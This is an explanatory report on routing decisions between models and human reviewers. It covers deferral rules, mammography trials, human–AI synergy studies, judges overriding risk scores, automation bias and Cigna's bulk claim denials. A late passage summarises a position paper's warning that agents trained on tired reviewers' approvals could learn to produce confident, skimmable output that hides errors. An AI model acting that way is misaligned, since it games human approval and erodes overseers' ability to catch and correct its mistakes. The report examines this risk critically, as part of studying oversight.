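A deferral rule gives only a yes or a no, which makes the formula difficult to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" whenever the person got that case right. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method leads to the best possible rule. If reviews are free, that rule is to defer when the person's chance of being right on such a case is higher than the probability of the model's most likely answer. However, Muric and Minton cite a later proof by Mozannar and colleagues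 that finding the best linear model and deferral rule together is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

These methods need records of what people decided, along with the correct answers. A bank that has only shown its analysts suspicious payments doesn't know how they would handle the others. The bank could have analysts judge a random sample of all payments, and let every payment in the sample go through whatever they decide. It would then learn how analysts handle the other payments, and how the payments they would have blocked turn out.

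Even then, a sample of 800 payments from the 5% group should contain only about 40 frauds. If the analyst catches 32 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. That range includes 72%, the minimum catch rate that makes reviewing the 20% group worthwhile, and it would be much wider for foreign payments alone or for each of ten analysts. The records also go out of date when staff leave or the analysts' work changes. For many organisations, a better start than a learned rule will be two thresholds and a realistic estimate of the reviewers' average performance, which can come from trials of people working with models.

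### Working to an error target

Some organisations would rather set an acceptable error rate than put a number on the harm each mistake does. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a system that lets the user set that rate. CARE passes a case to a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold calculated to keep wrong decisions within the rate.

CARE also learns from each review. If a reviewer corrects a driving system's judgment of a pedestrian at one junction, CARE adjusts its estimates for similar junctions, so it should need less help there in future. This learning makes the guarantee harder to keep, because the reviewed cases are not typical of all cases and each adjustment changes the model whose errors the system has already measured. CARE handles both problems with a form of conformal prediction that weights past reviews by their relevance to the current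 case. In the paper's tests on four datasets, from language, vision, driving and robotics, CARE made 25% to 81% fewer requests to people than the methods it was compared with.

The guarantee covers all decisions, including those a person makes, and the person's answer is correct by definition. So if the tolerance is 5% and people review half the cases, up to 10% of the decisions the system takes alone can be wrong. An organisation that wants to limit the error rate among those decisions (an error budget) would have to set the tolerance below that limit.

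An error budget can increase losses when reviewers make mistakes. With the bank's 950 payments under review, its system decides 9,050 alone and gets 23 wrong, or 0.25%. If a manager insists on 0.2%, the bank can comply by sending the 90% group to the analyst as well, which leaves the system with 18 errors in 9,000 decisions. But the system made only 5 errors in that group, all wrongful blocks. The analyst who catches 80% of frauds would release 9 fraudulent payments, and the change would cost the bank $1,905. The bank should therefore check the combined errors of the system and the analyst before it tightens the system's budget.

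### When uncertainty is a poor guide

Both cost-based bands and error targets rely on the system being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) tested when this holds. Using three collections of video and sensor recordings, they trained a model to recognise what people were doing. A robot could then act on the model's answer if the model's uncertainty was low, and otherwise switch to a cautious fallback such as waiting.

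Researchers trained models of different quality by using between 5% and 70% of the data. They counted a model as good enough to defer cases to a person if, in all three training runs, its uncertainty was reliably higher on its mistakes than on its correct predictions, and if it varied little between runs. Models met this standard at accuracies of about 33%, 58% and 70% on the three datasets. There is therefore no general level of accuracy at which deferral starts to work, so an organisation has to test its own model on its own cases.

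Once a model was good enough, how uncertainty was measured made little difference. The researchers compared seven measures, some from a single run of the model and others from 30 runs or three separately trained models. On the collection with the 58% mark, where the model was right 63.5% of the time, the measures agreed on whether to act or defer in about 98% or more of cases. The confidence threshold for acting had a much larger effect. If the robot acted only on the most confident 10% of answers, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%. In a simple simulation of a robot passing through a gap, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as looser thresholds let it act more often.

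Even so, one in five of the model's most confident answers was wrong, so a cautious threshold cannot make a mediocre model reliable. The researchers tested activity recognition and then ran a simplified simulation, in which they converted each activity into a left turn, a right turn or straight motion, so the results may not hold in a bank or hospital.

Their most worrying result was that the model's uncertainty was close to useless for spotting new kinds of activity that the researchers had held out of training. The bank's model could likewise give a 0.2% probability of fraud to a new kind of fraud that looks like an ordinary purchase, and the analyst would never see it.

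### Routing mammograms by score

Breast cancer screening provides a large real-world test of sending cases to people according to a score. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to this double reading or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

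*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after their own reading. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was obviously false.

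The score is a rank, not a probability. The manufacturer set it so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each number, although in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. A cut-off based on this rank lets a hospital plan how many second readings it will need, but it doesn't show that a second reading is worthwhile at that score.

The main question was whether the lighter reading would miss more cancers. Missed cancers can show up later as interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds or within two years of their last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*Lancet*, January 2026).

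| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not call back. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, while false positives barely changed (772 compared with 765).

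The trial of AI-supported mammography screening established that the interval cancer rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It did not establish that AI lowers the rate, although the press release that ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. The result is still valuable for a hospital that wants to save its radiologists' time.

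The rise in sensitivity also needs some caution, because AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. The results are partly reassuring because most of the extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. But as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

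MASAI does not test letting the system decide alone, because a radiologist read every image. Its cut-off determined whether a second radiologist also read the image, whereas the bank's thresholds determine whether a person reviews the case at all. Even in the extra-high-risk group, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women, despite the instruction. Automatically recalling all 655 women in that group would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place.

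The trial also does not isolate the effect of routing. Radiologists saw the risk score as they read and could then see the marks. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make them raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and overlook less on high-risk ones. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been found because of the marks or the scores, and a hospital that adopted only the routing might not find them. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening images.

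A Spanish trial came closer to automating the low-risk cases. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared two ways of reading the examinations of 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, examinations that Transpara classed as low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's limit. The recall rate went from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer, compared with about one in MASAI (83 more recalls for 76 more cancers).

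The Spanish team applied both strategies to every woman, so the trial estimates the effect of fully automating the reading of low-risk images, although radiologists still read those images under the standard strategy. Its main outcomes were workload, cancers found and recalls, which don't include cancers that both strategies missed. To find those, researchers would have to follow the women until the next screening round, as MASAI did.

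## Do people and models decide better together?

A review band depends on how many mistakes the reviewer makes, and that number may change once the reviewer can see the model's score. A bank that shows its analysts the score hopes that the model will help them catch more frauds and that they will correct some of the model's errors. To test the first hope, the bank has to compare their joint decisions with those the analysts make alone, and to test the second, with those the model makes alone. Researchers call it synergy when the analysts and the model do better together than either does alone.

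### Results across hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collects such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which AI agents carry out and keep up to date. The agents started from 1,759 records and followed citations until they had 15,495. They screened the abstracts, read the promising papers and extracted the results. By 26 October 2026 they had included 420 papers, all reporting peer-reviewed experiments that measured how well people did a task both alone and with a generative AI system, such as a chatbot.

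The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the meta-analysis converts each difference into standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

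AI therefore helped people on average, but a person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The size of this shortfall is uncertain. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces it to 0.20. The comparison also uses whichever of the two had the higher measured average, which may be high partly by chance, and this can exaggerate the loss when person and AI are about equally good. The agents may also have made mistakes, although a second AI system rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors.

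The averages are also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because about 93% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain these differences and found that AI improved people's performance more when the AI alone was better than the person alone. Combinations in which the person and the AI did different parts of the task did better on both comparisons. These findings are tentative, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

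*AutoAnalysis* leaves out simple predictive models like the bank's, but an earlier study by the same team covered mostly older kinds of AI. That study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that people and AI together did worse overall than the better of the two alone, with a loss of 0.23. The combination gained when the person outperformed the AI and lost when the AI outperformed the person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at 0.46 and the loss at 0.54. Organisations are most likely to adopt a model when it outperforms their staff, which is also when a person's changes to its answers are most likely to do harm.

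### Radiologists who saw a model's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested both comparisons with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For each reading, the radiologist saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with a model's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those diagnoses.

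The model, which used only the X-ray, ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the model's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the model's probability for a disease improved radiologists' assessments when that probability was close to zero, and made them worse when it was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but worsened the assessments of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to handle each case, given the model's probability and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was to let either the radiologist or the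 model decide alone. Few cases were best handled by a radiologist who could see the model's output.

The model dates from 2019, and a better one might change the result. The result doesn't depend on the particular reference diagnoses, since several alternatives gave similar patterns. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Judges and managers who override a score

Experiments like this one put professionals in an unusual situation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, instead studied decisions that bail judges made in their ordinary work in a large city in the eastern United States. A risk tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention before trial, and the judge could override it for any reason. Judges overrode about 12% of its release recommendations and more than half of its detention recommendations,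 or 18% overall.

A judge who overrides the tool may be stricter than its designers without being any worse at predicting who will offend, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This again raises the problem of selective labels, because nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

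On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These explanations are more tentative than the main result.

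The judges had little chance to learn anything the tool's designers had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. A judge who hears from lawyers and witnesses might have more to add.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. Comparisons between managers must account for differences in their applicants, but this result also does not support the idea that frequent overrides show good judgment.

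### Advice from language models

Language models can explain their answers, which might help people spot mistakes. In an early test reported by Margondai and colleagues, GPT-4 barely helped doctors with diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so letting the doctors decide lowered the score by 16 points.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of presenting an AI system's answers. They chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten in every condition. They then measured how often people followed its correct answers and how often people replaced its wrong answers with correct ones. One task used visual puzzles, which people working alone solved 24.6% of the time. The other used logic questions from an American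 law school admission test.

| Task and help given | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with a written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, routed by score | 95.0% | 31.2% | **69.5%** |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, with a written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | **72.5%** |

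People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations for the logic questions did clearly better than the AI alone. No group answered these questions without AI, so the experiment cannot show that people with AI also did better than people without it. On the puzzles, adding explanations from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its answers had no measurable benefit. In a separate experiment with the same kind of puzzle, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

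The researchers calculated the routing result from the answers of people who saw probabilities; no participants worked under the routing arrangement itself. The calculation used the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. The improvement over 60.5% suggests that people were overruling the AI when they should have accepted its answer. But with only 20 people in each group, the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

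### Why the combination can lose

These figures fit a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of cases the model gets right, *a* the share of its correct answers that the person accepts, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Together they are right in a share of cases equal to

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

This is higher than *q* only if

(1 − *q*) × *c* > *q* × (1 − *a*)

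A person improves on the model's accuracy only if he corrects more mistakes than he introduces. As the model improves, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If a model is right 95% of the time and the person rejects 2% of its correct answers, he must correct 38% of its mistakes for the pair to match the model's accuracy. The people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations beat an AI with 60% accuracy. If they had behaved in the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored 85%, which is worse than the AI alone.

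People do follow wrong advice. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them incorrect suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inattention may explain some of this, but incentives can matter too. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges take less of the blame for a bad decision if they followed a recommendation.

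Agarwal and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, giving the model too little weight, with a formula for how a person updates the log-odds that a disease is present:

log-odds after advice = *b* × evidence from the model + *d* × log-odds before advice

An ideal reader would set both weights to 1 and count only the evidence the model adds to what the reader already knows. The radiologists gave the model's output less weight than their own judgment and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

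A radiologist whose only mistake is giving the model too little weight still moves in the right direction, so its advice can't make his decisions worse, though he may do worse than the model alone. Double counting, however, can make his decisions worse than they were without the model, because he becomes too sure of what he has already seen.

This error can be large when a disease is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, it rises to 83%. But if the doctor and the model always react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes their agreement as confirmation may then treat a patient who is very probably healthy.

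### When double counting favours automation

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake, known as correlation neglect, outweighs the value of the model's advice. In their model, a person and an AI system estimate an unknown quantity from separate pieces of evidence, some of which both have seen. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Precision measures how good each source is, and equals 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *τ*ₕ that of the person's evidence and *τ*ₐ that of the AI's. The average squared errors are then

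person alone: 1 / (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ)

AI alone: 1 / (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₐ)

person with AI: 1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ

The last formula assumes that the person treats all the AI's evidence as new. The first term is the error if all of it were new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ are both 1, the pair does better than either member alone only when the overlap is below these limits.

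| Precision of the AI's evidence | Error, person alone | Error, AI alone | Overlap must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 21% |

If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. With more overlap, a weak AI makes them worse, because it adds little new evidence and the person counts the shared evidence twice. When the AI is much better than the person, the pair beats the AI alone only if the overlap is very low. For example, if the AI's precision is 3 and the overlap is 25%, the pair's error is 0.26 and the AI's is 0.25. If the person allowed for the overlap, the pair's error would fall to about 0.245, so the AI alone does better here only because the person counts the shared evidence twice.

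Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI improves and people don't learn to use it better. But in their model, some evidence may be out of the AI's reach, which limits its precision. If that limit is low enough, automation never becomes the best choice. Their model also uses a single arrangement for each type of task, whereas an organisation can route each case separately. They advise training AI to predict what people miss and helping people see which parts of its output are new to them. For the bank, this might mean telling an analyst that a card was used in two countries within an hour, instead of showing a score based mainly on the amount and merchant already on the screen.

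### What people can still add

The best reason to involve people is that they often know things the model does not. Clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who correctly combined the radiologists' judgments with the model's probabilities would rank cases better than the model alone, with an AUC of 0.88 instead of 0.85. Developers may eventually give the model that history, but privacy rules and the work of preparing records make it hard to obtain. The successful 10% of judges show that some people can use extra information well, even in a brief procedure, but the other 90% had access to the same kind of information, so having it doesn't guarantee that a particular reviewer will help.

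People may also do better on unusual cases. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the work was within its abilities. On a task just outside those abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. They could not have predicted this from the model's average accuracy, because it was measured on other tasks.

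Tests can also exaggerate a model's advantage over people. In one study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and they were not allowed to search the internet or consult colleagues, as they could at work. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. An organisation that relies on published results may therefore overestimate the model and underestimate its staff.

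Comparing judges with a risk tool shows who decides better only if both have the same aim. They did in the bail study, because the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, judges may legitimately pursue several aims, so a judge who departed from a risk score might look inaccurate while doing exactly what the law asks.

### A comparison any organisation can run

The bank cannot tell from published averages whether its analysts help, but it can find out by comparing four arrangements on the same payments: the model alone, the analyst alone, the analyst shown the model's score, and routing by score. It needs to test only the 5% and 20% groups, because only those fall inside a perfect analyst's review band.

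Suppose the analyst catches 60% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine payments without the score. With the score on the screen, a low number reassures the analyst and a high one alarms them. In the 5% group, the catch rate falls to 45% and wrongful blocks fall to 3%. In the 20% group, the catch rate rises to 80% and wrongful blocks rise to 30%. The costs, including fees, are as follows.

| Arrangement | 5% group | 20% group | Total |
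|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $8,000 | $2,400 | $10,400 |
| Analyst alone | $7,160 | $3,120 | $10,280 |
| Analyst with the score | $8,056 | $2,520 | $10,576 |
| Routing: analyst alone for the 5% group, model for the 20% group | $7,160 | $2,400 | **$9,560** |

The analyst with the score does worse than either the analyst or the model alone, but routing does better than all three. If the bank had compared only the analyst with and without the score, it might have hidden the score and kept sending the analyst both groups, at an extra cost of $720.

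The measured error rates are inputs to the formulas for the review band. For an analyst who misses 40% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine payments, the band runs from 4.1% to 15.2%, which contains the 5% group but not the 20% group. If the analyst could see the score, neither group would be worth reviewing. What the analyst can see therefore affects which payments the bank should send for review, so the bank has to measure error rates under the conditions in which its analysts will work.

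To keep the comparison fair, the bank can copy a design that Agarwal and colleagues used with some of their radiologists. Each radiologist assessed the same patients under every condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they were less likely to remember their earlier answers. As in any test of its analysts, the bank should let the payments through whatever the analysts decide. This adds nothing to fraud losses in the 5% group, because the bank's system lets those payments through anyway. In the 20% group, it adds an expected $24 per payment.

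The 40 frauds expected among 800 payments in the 5% group are too few for this test. If analysts caught 60% of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, and reviews there are worthwhile only if it is above 49.5%. To narrow the range to ten points either way, the bank would need about 92 frauds, or roughly 1,840 payments from that group. Reviewing them once would cost about $7,400. Since routing saves $840 per 10,000 payments compared with the model alone, those reviews would pay for themselves after about 90,000 payments. The differences between judges suggest that the bank should test each analyst separately, which would take many more reviews.

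The bank can calculate the routing result from the other arrangements, but it should then try the rule on new payments, because choosing the cheapest option for each group favours options that did well in the test by chance. The trial may also change the analysts' behaviour. Once they know that the system sends them only payments with scores in a certain range, they can infer roughly what a payment scored from the fact that they received it, even if the screen doesn't show the score.

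## Why human review turns into a formality, and what prevents it

Analysts may catch a smaller share of frauds in daily review than in the bank's test, because frauds are rare, the queue is long and nobody checks their answers. If an analyst who caught 80% of frauds in the test later catches fewer than half, the bank would do better to let the payments in the 5% group through without review.

### How reviewers stop catching errors

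Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. An analyst with this bias might see a high score and block a customer whose plane ticket explains a foreign payment, or see a low score and release an odd payment. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Green also cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

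Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and the system makes one error per 1,000 cases. The reviewer will see an error about once every ten hours, and on about half of days with seven hours of reviewing will see none. A reviewer who approved every case without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

A careful reviewer, by contrast, gets little encouragement. If he wrongly objects to 1% of the correct cases, he will raise about ten false alarms for every real error he sees. The colleagues who handle his objections will learn that most of these objections are mistaken, and he may learn it too.

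Thirty-six seconds per case may also be too short. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer has time for only 20 an hour. He can skim every case, or he can check one in five and approve the rest unread. If he checks one in five, he will properly examine a case with an error about once every 50 hours. AI agents make this worse because they produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that real oversight of general-purpose AI needs the same time and expertise that the system was supposed to free up. This is less of a problem when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as when a clerk confirms that a cited court case exists.

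Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained that as a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on. Yet they have to step in when it fails, which is often when the work is hardest. Green adds that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Beginners may never acquire the skill. The Straits Times notes that airlines address the loss of skill partly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time. A bank could have its analysts judge some payments each week without the model, though this would leave them less time for the queue.

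Some reviewers notice an error and approve it anyway because approving is easier or seems safer than objecting. Green notes that some agencies have required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. If an objection takes six minutes to write up, a reviewer with a target of 100 cases an hour could have handled ten other cases in that time. Like a bail judge, he may also expect less blame for a mistake if he followed the system's recommendation. These errors are hard to count because the records don't show whether a reviewer had doubts about a case he approved.

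### Batch denials at Cigna

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing denials in bulk. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. According to former employees, when a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for denial and a doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

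Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Former executives said that the usual process for denying a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, less than the usual review would have cost.

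Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside the company read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

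Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna said in court that the lawsuits that followed rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

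Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so when they used the PxDx algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

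At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so his ruling was not a finding that Cigna had done these things. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients also lost their other claims, because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they offered none to the contrary. The other three could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties under the plans and broken California's unfair competition law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had violated federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

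By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to file their arguments about whether the case can go ahead as a class action between October 2026 and March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

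If the former employees are right, the doctors did not have the patient file in front of them, so paying closer attention would have caught few additional errors. The company still collected the signatures that the rules required, but it had removed the review they were supposed to represent.

### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

Green argues that requirements for human oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can get around this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes from experiments and from records of judges' decisions that people cannot reliably do what these policies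 require. The promise of a human check reassures the public and lets the agency avoid fixing or abandoning a faulty tool.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. He says that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

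Oversight requirements also affect who takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the moral and legal responsibility when a complex automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the people who chose the system had more power to prevent the mistake.

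Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the criticism to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of these systems weakens the judgment that a supervisor needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, and developers train the agent on those approvals. The agent then learns to produce more output like that, which makes the next error harder to notice.

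Their position paper does not estimate how quickly people's judgment declines, and some of the evidence it cites is indirect. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show whether they would miss more of an agent's errors. Mitchell and her co-authors answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. This is a good reply for agents that act immediately, but a weaker one for agents that wait as long as their users need.

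Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also broader than his evidence. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Green himself cites an evaluation in which staff using the Allegheny child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors. His proposal is easier to accept. He wants agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned oversight work, and to get public approval, before they use either.

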